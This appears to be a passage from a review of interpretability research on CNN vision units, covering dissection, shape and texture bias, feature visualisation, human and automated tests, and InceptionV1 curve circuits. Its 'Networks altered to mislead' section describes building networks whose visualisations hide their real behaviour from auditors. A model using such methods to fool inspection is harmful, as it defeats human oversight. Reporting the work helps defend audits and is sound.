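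The two groups also selected units differently. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units were important, while Bau and colleagues examined what important units detected. Class selectivity also misses units that respond to a concept, such as fur or snow, that many classes share. In VGG-16, the units that mattered to many classes matched concepts best.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita that tested one feature, edge orientation. Removing units with a strong preference for one orientation harmed classification more than removing units with a weak preference. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that, in a network trained without category labels, switching off face-selective and scene-selective units caused different, predictable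 recognition problems.

Morcos and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who ranks units by class selectivity and assumes the top ones matter most to the network as a whole. But their results do not show that units responding to a clear concept are unimportant.

### Whether an "airplane unit" detects airplanes

The scene networks had no labels for airplanes, but unit 150 in the 2020 study's VGG-16 matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. A simple threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy when both groups were weighted equally.

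That is less impressive when airplanes are rare. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so 100,000 images spread evenly across the classes would include 200 airplanes. If the unit missed 14.4% of airplanes and responded to 14.4% of everything else, it would respond to 171 airplanes and about 14,400 other images.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that this problem was general. They examined thousands of units in AlexNet, as well as units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. The most selective units missed many examples of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

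Gale and colleagues also found that the class selectivity index can mislead. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on one in ten bed photographs and one in a hundred other photographs, and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 1 for beds and 0.1 for everything else, so its index is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, although it doesn't respond to nine in ten bed photographs. They conclude that CNNs do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That follows if a detector has to work alone, but the ablation results require only that each unit contribute some evidence, which later layers combine.

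### Texture or object

A more difficult problem is that a unit that detects fur can be labeled "dog". Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 dog pixels, and a unit marks 300 of them, all fur, plus 100 pixels of a woolly rug. Its IoU with "dog" is 300/1,100, or 0.27, which is higher than the 0.22 of the best dog unit Bau and colleagues found in their ResNet. A unit that recognized a dog's outline could get the same score. Ablation would not distinguish the two units, because removing either one would make the network worse at recognizing dogs. Only unusual images can distinguish them, such as a furry rug with no dog or a dog without fur.

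In one example of this ambiguity from the original study, people described an AlexNet unit as detecting windows, while the algorithm labelled it "chequered". Zhou and colleagues also retrained an object network on scenes and found that a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 117 units in that unit's layer whose label changed, 96 changed to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 to a similar type of object.

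Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether whole networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

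The training images were largely responsible for this reliance on texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape share rose from 22% to 81%. Ordinary ImageNet photographs can be classified without much use of shape. A modified ResNet whose units each covered only 9×9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of them. A network of the same design reached only 10.0% on the repainted images.

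In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the view, held by many researchers for several years, that texture bias is a basic property of CNNs. They pointed out that the texture in the conflicting images also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

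Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
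| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks because the treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, a limitation the paper mentions. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, since both saw the same altered images.

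The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, so some of what they call texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both studies indicate that older CNNs depended more than people do on small-scale detail. The later study undermines the claim that this detail is mainly surface texture, and both show that training can change what networks rely on. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) adds another example, in which training on images that imitate the development of human sight made networks rely more on shape.

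Researchers still dispute the measurements in 2026. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when an image's shape and texture conflicted, people often disagreed about which texture it contained. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, they scored 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. The shape share also doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues also criticize Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture. In their own test, Kim and colleagues use separate shape and texture images and score each cue independently.

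These experiments test the output of the whole network, so they cannot show what a particular unit detects. But they make it risky to assume that a unit in an older ImageNet network is an object detector, especially if it was labeled using ordinary photographs, where texture and object occur together.

Newer labelling methods have addressed a related weakness, the fixed list of concepts. If the list has no word for fur, a fur unit gets the nearest available label or none. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several alternatives, including combined labels such as "cat OR dog" for units that respond to unrelated things, and descriptions written by a language model. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept, generates pictures of it, checks how strongly the unit responds, and revises the proposal. On average, 25% of the concepts it found were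 missing from predefined lists. Because the method makes its own pictures, it could test a "dog" unit on fur without a dog.

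## Whether a description of a unit predicts its behaviour

Researchers usually describe a unit from the photographs that activate it most, called dataset examples, or from an artificial image made to activate it, called a feature visualisation. After seeing either, people can often predict which of two new images will strongly activate the unit and which will hardly activate it. They do much worse when the activations are less extreme.

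### Making an image for a unit

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a method that resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It starts from random noise. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, a, and every pixel of the image x then moves a small step in the direction that raises it:

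x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. This is gradient ascent, and each of the article's images took 2,560 steps. Most of the images maximise a whole channel instead of a unit at one position.

For the 3×3 kernel with rows of (−1, 0, 1), the rate of change for each pixel is that pixel's weight. If the starting noise activates the unit a little, each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one, until the patch shows an edge from dark to bright. The middle column has a weight of zero, so it keeps its random starting values, which a viewer might mistake for part of the pattern.

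In a deep network, the plain method produces images full of fine noise that activate the unit strongly but do not resemble anything in a photograph. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they think strides are an important part of the cause. With a kernel of width 3 and a stride of 2, every second pixel feeds two units and the pixels in between feed only one. The gradient therefore alternates between stronger and weaker, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the image.

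Getting a recognisable picture requires regularisation, meaning extra constraints that favour natural-looking images. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, although this also suppresses real edges. Another shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. A third restricts the search to images that a generator, such as a GAN, can produce. The resulting images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which come from the generator.

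### Synthetic images and dataset examples

When two things usually occur together, such as dogs and fur, dataset examples cannot show which one activates a unit. Gradient ascent can help separate them because it adds to an image only what raises the unit's activation, but a single image made this way may show only one of the things that activate the unit.

The first image generated to activate one channel of InceptionV1 contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images together, penalising similarity between them, and some of these had no eyes. The channel responded mostly to the texture of fur, and the dataset images that activated it included a spoon of similar colour and texture. Images generated for another channel showed cats, foxes and cars.

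Both methods usually show only a unit's strongest responses, which may not be typical. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 50 photographs of dog faces, 6 on 5,000 photographs of carpets and 0 on everything else. The nine photographs that activate it most all show dogs, so a researcher would probably label it "dog face". But carpets make up 99% of the photographs that activate it and 98% of its total activation.

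### Tests with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much reference images help people predict a channel's activation. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, so the test measured the best performance that could be expected.

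The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

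Synthetic images therefore carry information about a channel, but ordinary photographs carry more, at least for predicting responses to other photographs. However, a correct choice does not prove that the participant had a correct description in mind. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had picked the right image and could not explain how.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave crowd workers the same kind of test for nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet to a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. About 30 people judged each of 767 units. Workers scored about 80% on every network when the references were photographs, and lower when they were synthetic images. No network was easier to interpret than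 GoogLeNet, and workers scored lower on the ConvNeXt and the ViT, although most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

These scores depended heavily on extreme images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but asked about less extreme photographs. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and fell almost to chance with synthetic references. Units that were easy in the first test often became hard. The researchers expected a unit to behave similarly on both sets of images because its activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But a unit like the dog-and-carpet one could also have a smooth distribution if its activations on the two kinds of picture overlapped.

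In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in a control experiment that the format of the test also inflates the scores. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have scored 50%, but they reached 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, because the weakly activating references still helped them rule out the wrong answer. In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and this ViT 80%. ResNet-50 was therefore 23 points above its control score and the ViT 26 or 27 points above its own, which reverses their order. Knowing what a unit ignores is arguably part of understanding it, but small differences between networks in this test mean little.

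### An automated score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way with human judges would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the judges with DreamSim, a program its developers tuned to match human ratings of how similar two images look.

Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images. The similarity s(q, E) is the average similarity of an image q to the references in E. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

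p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The constant α is fitted to human scores for 5% of the units. If q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45, the bracket is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which is positive, so p is above 0.5. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

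The score correlated with human results at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also worked on previously untested units. The researchers selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 people found the high-scoring units much easier than random ones and the low-scoring units much harder.

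Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The networks differed mainly in how many very low-scoring units they had, since their highest-scoring units scored about the same. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. Wider layers tended to score higher, perhaps because they have enough units to represent more features separately.

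As a ResNet-50 was trained, the score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the images, then fell as accuracy continued to improve. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours or basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. The score was already above chance before training began, when the units seemed to respond mainly to colour. A high score therefore means that a unit's strongest images look alike, even if the unit does nothing useful for classification.

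The decline with accuracy may also depend on the measure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses different automated measures and reports that smaller, less accurate CNNs usually score lower, as do ViTs.

### Locating and naming features in vision transformers

To avoid the two-choice format, Colin and colleagues showed participants a synthetic image for a feature and nine photographs with heatmaps of where the feature was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words, and a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The study covered six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

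| Network | Training data | Locating (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

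ViT-B did better on both tasks than the four general-purpose models below it, which are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so a feature that seems clear may not be. The networks whose features were active in small, compact regions had the best scores.

Colin and colleagues found correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy of between −0.48 and −0.60, about the same as across the 835 networks. They conclude that the two are unrelated, but their six networks are too few to establish or rule out a relationship of that size.

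None of the six networks is a CNN. The study also tested only the last layer of each network, and its features were directions found with sparse autoencoders rather than single units. The result about compact regions may not hold for CNN units either, because the nine-network study looked for a similar pattern among single units, mostly in CNNs, and found no reliable one.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about CNNs. It reports a two-choice test of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with 481 people. They consistently found learned directions easier to recognise than single units, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG-16, but the difference appeared only when people judged directions. Tests of single units can therefore make a CNN look less interpretable than it is, although an exploratory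 check with the automated score found no systematic benefit from directions.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with how they processed photographs. In one example, they started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit amounts to:

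B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A matches the activation of the feather unit. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A matches the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a doughnut, although on photographs A responds only to feathers. Replacing every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

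A second method, which needed no classifier, added terms to a hidden layer of ResNet-50. These terms stay at zero for every photograph but dominate at the much higher activations that synthetic images reach. The synthetic images for all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor.

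Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, because ordinary networks are not built to deceive. They made a visualisation for each output class and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, activations for a visualisation of "cat" resembled those for cat photographs about as little as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third. This suggests that the visualisations activate the output units largely by a different route from photographs. The test covered only output units. Visualisations of early hidden units may be more faithful, since fewer layers precede those units.

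### What an extreme image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method based on extremes. They assume that visualisation works perfectly and gives the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, along with both values. Guessing the midpoint of these values for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, the two images and their values cannot guarantee a smaller error, however they are used. They also cannot guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

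Visualising the inputs that give a unit its lowest and highest activations may not show how it responds to other inputs, because very different functions can share the same extremes. Suppose one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Both units are lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, the first has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

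| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its activation? | Can we tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It never decreases as an input increases | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| Its activation changes slowly, within a known limit | No | Yes, if the limit is low enough |
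| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Units in a deep CNN depend on thousands of pixels through many ReLUs, so they do not meet the conditions in the last two rows. A visualisation can still be informative without the guarantees that the proof concerns, as the 82% in the first test with people shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may fail, because others have shown how to manipulate dataset examples too.

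## Reading a curve detector from the weights

Dataset examples and visualisations show which inputs activate a unit, but not how the network computes the activation. In 2020 and 2021 the Circuits project, started by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI, tried to work this out for InceptionV1 by following the weights from layer to layer. Its study of ten curve detectors is the best-documented example of a CNN computation that people can understand.

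Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based the project on three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic parts of a network. They correspond to directions, often to single units, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

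The second claim depends on the first, because a weight between two hidden units means little until we know what both units detect. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) therefore uses a unit's visualisation like a variable name in a program. A picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409", and it makes the weights connected to that unit easier to interpret.

### From edges to curves

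The first five layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 channels. The curve detectors are in the fifth, mixed3b, and depend on simpler features in the four layers before it:

| Layer | Kernel | Features that lead to curves |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | Edges at one orientation |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | Edges at one orientation, whichever side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | Short lines and tiny curves |
| mixed3a | 5×5 | Lines and early curves |
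| mixed3b | 5×5 | Curves with a radius of around 60 pixels |

The edge detectors in the first layer are mostly Gabor filters, kernels with a few light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. They tend to come in pairs, one the negative of the other. A unit in the second layer adds the two kernels in a pair, so it responds to an edge whichever side is lighter, like the earlier unit that added two mirror-image kernels. The third layer joins these edge pieces into lines and very small curves, and the fourth combines them into larger ones.

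A unit in mixed3b depends on a region up to 91 pixels wide, according to the receptive-field formula. A region that size can hold about a quarter of a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, so each detector responds to an arc at one orientation.

### Weights along the tangent

A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to a later curve detector. Activity at a position with a positive weight raises the later detector's activation (excitation), and activity at a position with a negative weight lowers it (inhibition).

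When the early and later units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, with zeros or small negative weights around it. The later unit adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the large curve's path, each aligned with the large curve's direction (its tangent) at that point. When the early unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

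A simplified detector for arches (∩) shows why both positive and negative weights help. Suppose its weights from the early arch detector are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) in the top row, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) in the second and zeros below. Its weights from the early cup detector (∪) are the negatives of these. The early arch detector outputs 1 for a piece of arch and 0.3 for a piece of cup, and the early cup detector does the reverse. A full arch contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 at each of five positions, or 3.5 in all. Pieces of cup at those positions add up to −3.5, which ReLU sets to zero. A straight line that activates both early detectors equally contributes nothing.

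The early curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation, while those in mixed3b do not. Inhibition probably explains the difference.

The ten detectors use roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to different orientations. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared four detectors 90 degrees apart and found that the grids of weights rotate with the detectors' preferred orientations. They also call this equivariance, because rotating the image has about the same effect as swapping the units. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the pattern is less tidy in the other detectors.

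These grids are not quite the weights that the network stores. The 5×5 kernels read the mixed3a channels only after the branch's 1×1 layer has reduced their number. To get a single weight from an input channel to the curve detector at grid position (i, j), the researchers multiplied the two sets together:

w(i, j) = Σ_m v_m(i, j) · u_m

Here u_m is the weight from the input channel to reduced channel m, and v_m(i, j) is the weight from reduced channel m to the curve detector. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two steps, the same shortcut that failed in the two-kernel example. The clean shapes in the grids suggest that the shortcut does less harm here, but they aren't enough to prove it.

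### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. The first four rely on the units' responses and the last three on the weights:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images made to activate a detector reliably contain curves |
| Dataset examples | Strong activations go with curves at the right orientation, moderate ones with imperfect or tilted curves |
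| Drawn examples | Drawn curves activate a detector near its own orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly |
| Joint tuning | When a photograph rotates, one detector's activation fades as the next one's rises |
| Implementation | The weights from earlier layers amount to a method for detecting curves |
| Use | Later units that read the detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
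| Handwritten weights | Detectors with weights set by hand behave much like the originals |

The project examined unit 379 of mixed3b, or 3b:379, most closely. The unit is active in about 11% of cases, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. The researchers sampled photographs from every band of its activation range to avoid judging it only by its most extreme images. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves.

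To weigh strong and weak activations together, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the unit's average, or expected, activation. An activation of 500 in one image in 1,000 adds 0.5 to the average, as much as an activation of 5 in one image in ten. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's expected activation.

The 55% for curves compares well with the 2% for the label "dog face" in the earlier dog-and-carpet example, and the true share may be higher. When the researchers visualised which features in the previous layer had activated the unit, they found that many images without a labelled curve contained faint curves Cammarata had missed.

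A sceptic can object that 45% of the unit's output comes from images in which a careful observer saw no suitable curve. The visualisations are weak evidence against this objection because they are built from the features that the unit takes as input, many of which are lines and small curves. The unit also seems to miss many curves. When images are weighted by how common they are, most of those labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all, although the researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. Strong activation is therefore good evidence of a curve, but weak activation is not, and a curve may be present even when the unit is inactive.

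Drawings gave evidence that unit 3b:379 detects curves rather than clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that activate it most strongly. Simple drawn arcs raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The unit responded to arcs with a wide range of radii, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Its activation also rose as the researchers gradually rounded a sharp angle into an arc.

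In the same drawings, some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The label "detects curves" therefore predicts the unit's response to a type of curve better than its response to any particular drawing.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation in *Curve Circuits* by building their own curve detectors. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial detectors had similar activations to the originals.

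Rohin Shah reports in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the work that one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at those of the original network. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but Shah estimates that rotated copies reduce the amount to learn by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

Because the handmade detectors worked, the result shows that edges, lines and small curves, combined along the tangent, are enough to detect a drawn curve. The original network may also use other information. According to Shah, the handmade version could not handle varied colours and textures as the original does. Some of the weights that the explanation leaves out probably help the original handle them, and Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many small weights in the detectors.

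### Fine detail next to blur

People would expect a vision system to detect curves, which makes curve detectors easier to find and perhaps easier to see where there are none. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature that the project's researchers did not expect. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and to smooth or blurred areas on the other. One responds strongly where a hummingbird's sharp head feathers meet an out-of-focus background.

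All fifteen get their strongest inputs from the same two groups of units in conv2d2, one for fine detail and one for coarse. To check that the groups were real, the researchers approximated the weight from input channel c, at grid position (i, j), to detector o as a sum of two products:

w_o(c, i, j) ≈ h(c) · p_o(i, j) + l(c) · q_o(i, j)

The numbers h(c) and l(c) are never negative and give the channel's share in the fine-detail and coarse-detail groups. The grids p_o and q_o show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. For a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, p_o is positive on the left and negative on the right, and q_o is nearly the opposite. The other detectors use the same two groups with rotated grids. In tests on drawn patterns, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

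The network seems to use these detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 mixed3b units most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. These later units often respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense because there is a boundary in either case.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Curves and blur are simple features close to the input, but the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues describe is deeper in the network and spans four layers. Across three of those layers, units for left-facing heads and units for right-facing heads form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other at each step. Later units add the two pathways together and respond to a head facing either way. Units within each pathway are also sensitive to position. For example, a head excites a unit for a head with a neck only when the head is on the correct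 side.

The network could have learned a simpler solution that adds up eyes, snouts and fur wherever they appear. The circuit is therefore evidence against the view that deep units respond only to a jumble of textures and parts. The later detectors may still respond partly in this way, because Olah and colleagues also found more direct connections to them from detectors for parts of the head, bypassing the left and right pathways.

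Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the explanation of the detector's role, but he gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much the network depends on the detector.

### The cost of reading a circuit

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They thought they had understood the basics at first glance, so they spent most of that time checking and filling in details. By Olah's count in 2020, the project's researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. If the early layers are the first five, they understood only about a quarter of the later units. Some units are also harder to use in a circuit because they respond to unrelated things. One, for example, is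 active for both cats and cars.

Even the ten curve detectors do not cover every orientation, although *Zoom In* describes them as doing so. Closer measurement showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found curve-detecting directions in several of them.

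### Similar features in other networks

Studying one network in this much detail is more useful if the results carry over to others. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence that they do "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50 as well as in InceptionV1, and had found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on scenes. They also warned that different features can have similar activations, as with detectors for fur and for a dog's body. Finding the same features connected by the same pattern of weights would be better evidence.

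*High-Low Frequency Detectors* provides this for one circuit. The detectors appear between 29% and 33% of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the ResNet. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, the researchers split the weights as before and again found one group for fine detail and one for coarse, with nearly opposite signs. Some of these networks lack InceptionV1's 1×1 reduction, so that design feature cannot fully explain the pattern.

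There is less evidence for the curve circuit. Distill, the online journal that published the project, announced three articles on curve detectors, but only the first two appeared. The third was to compare networks. In a related experiment, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half the units to form families of 16 rotated copies. They did not tune the network and its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur like those in InceptionV1.

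All these networks are CNNs trained on photographs, and the features they share are mostly simple. Outside vision, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found much less agreement among small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several in parallel. So networks that learn the same task from the same data can contain different circuits.

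Some evidence also comes from animals. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that discovering a feature in artificial networks and then finding it in a brain would very strongly support universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in mice and trained CNNs to predict the neurons' responses. For each neuron, they used the CNNs to make 20 images that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to activate it strongly, then showed such images to the mice to check the predictions.

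Many of the mouse neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to a fixed pattern, and the other to almost any section of a particular texture. In about 77% of the neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors in CNNs, and they found that the division between the two parts often lines up with the edges of objects. The match is only partial, because the CNN units do not need a fixed pattern on one side. The recordings also do not show whether the mouse neurons combine separate inputs for fine and coarse detail, as the CNN units do.

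## Why one unit can carry several features

Researchers can trace a curve through the layers because each curve detector has one main meaning. InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 responds to at least three features, which Olah and colleagues list as cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate the unit show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the three features do not seem to share some subtle property. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

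### One weight, 25 connections

A weight between a wheel detector and a car detector is easy to interpret, since wheels are evidence for a car. If the earlier unit instead responds to five unrelated things and the later unit to another five, a single weight connects 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. Suppose the weight is 0.8, the earlier unit's five include car fronts and cat faces, and the later unit's five include trucks. A car front that gives the earlier unit an activation of 1 adds 0.8 to the later unit's sum, which seems useful for detecting trucks. A cat face that produces the same activation also adds 0.8, and other weights may have to cancel it. The weight alone does not show which of the 25 pairings help the network and which are side effects.

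Polysemantic units seem to be more common in later layers. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) took the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in the last two stages of a ResNet-50. They scored how well the patches split into separate groups with different class labels and different descriptions. Channels in the last stage scored much higher than those in the stage before. One part of the score, meant to check that the groups were real, is doubtful. It compares them with groups found after rotating all the patch vectors together, but a rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so it cannot remove any groups.

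### Cars stored in dog units

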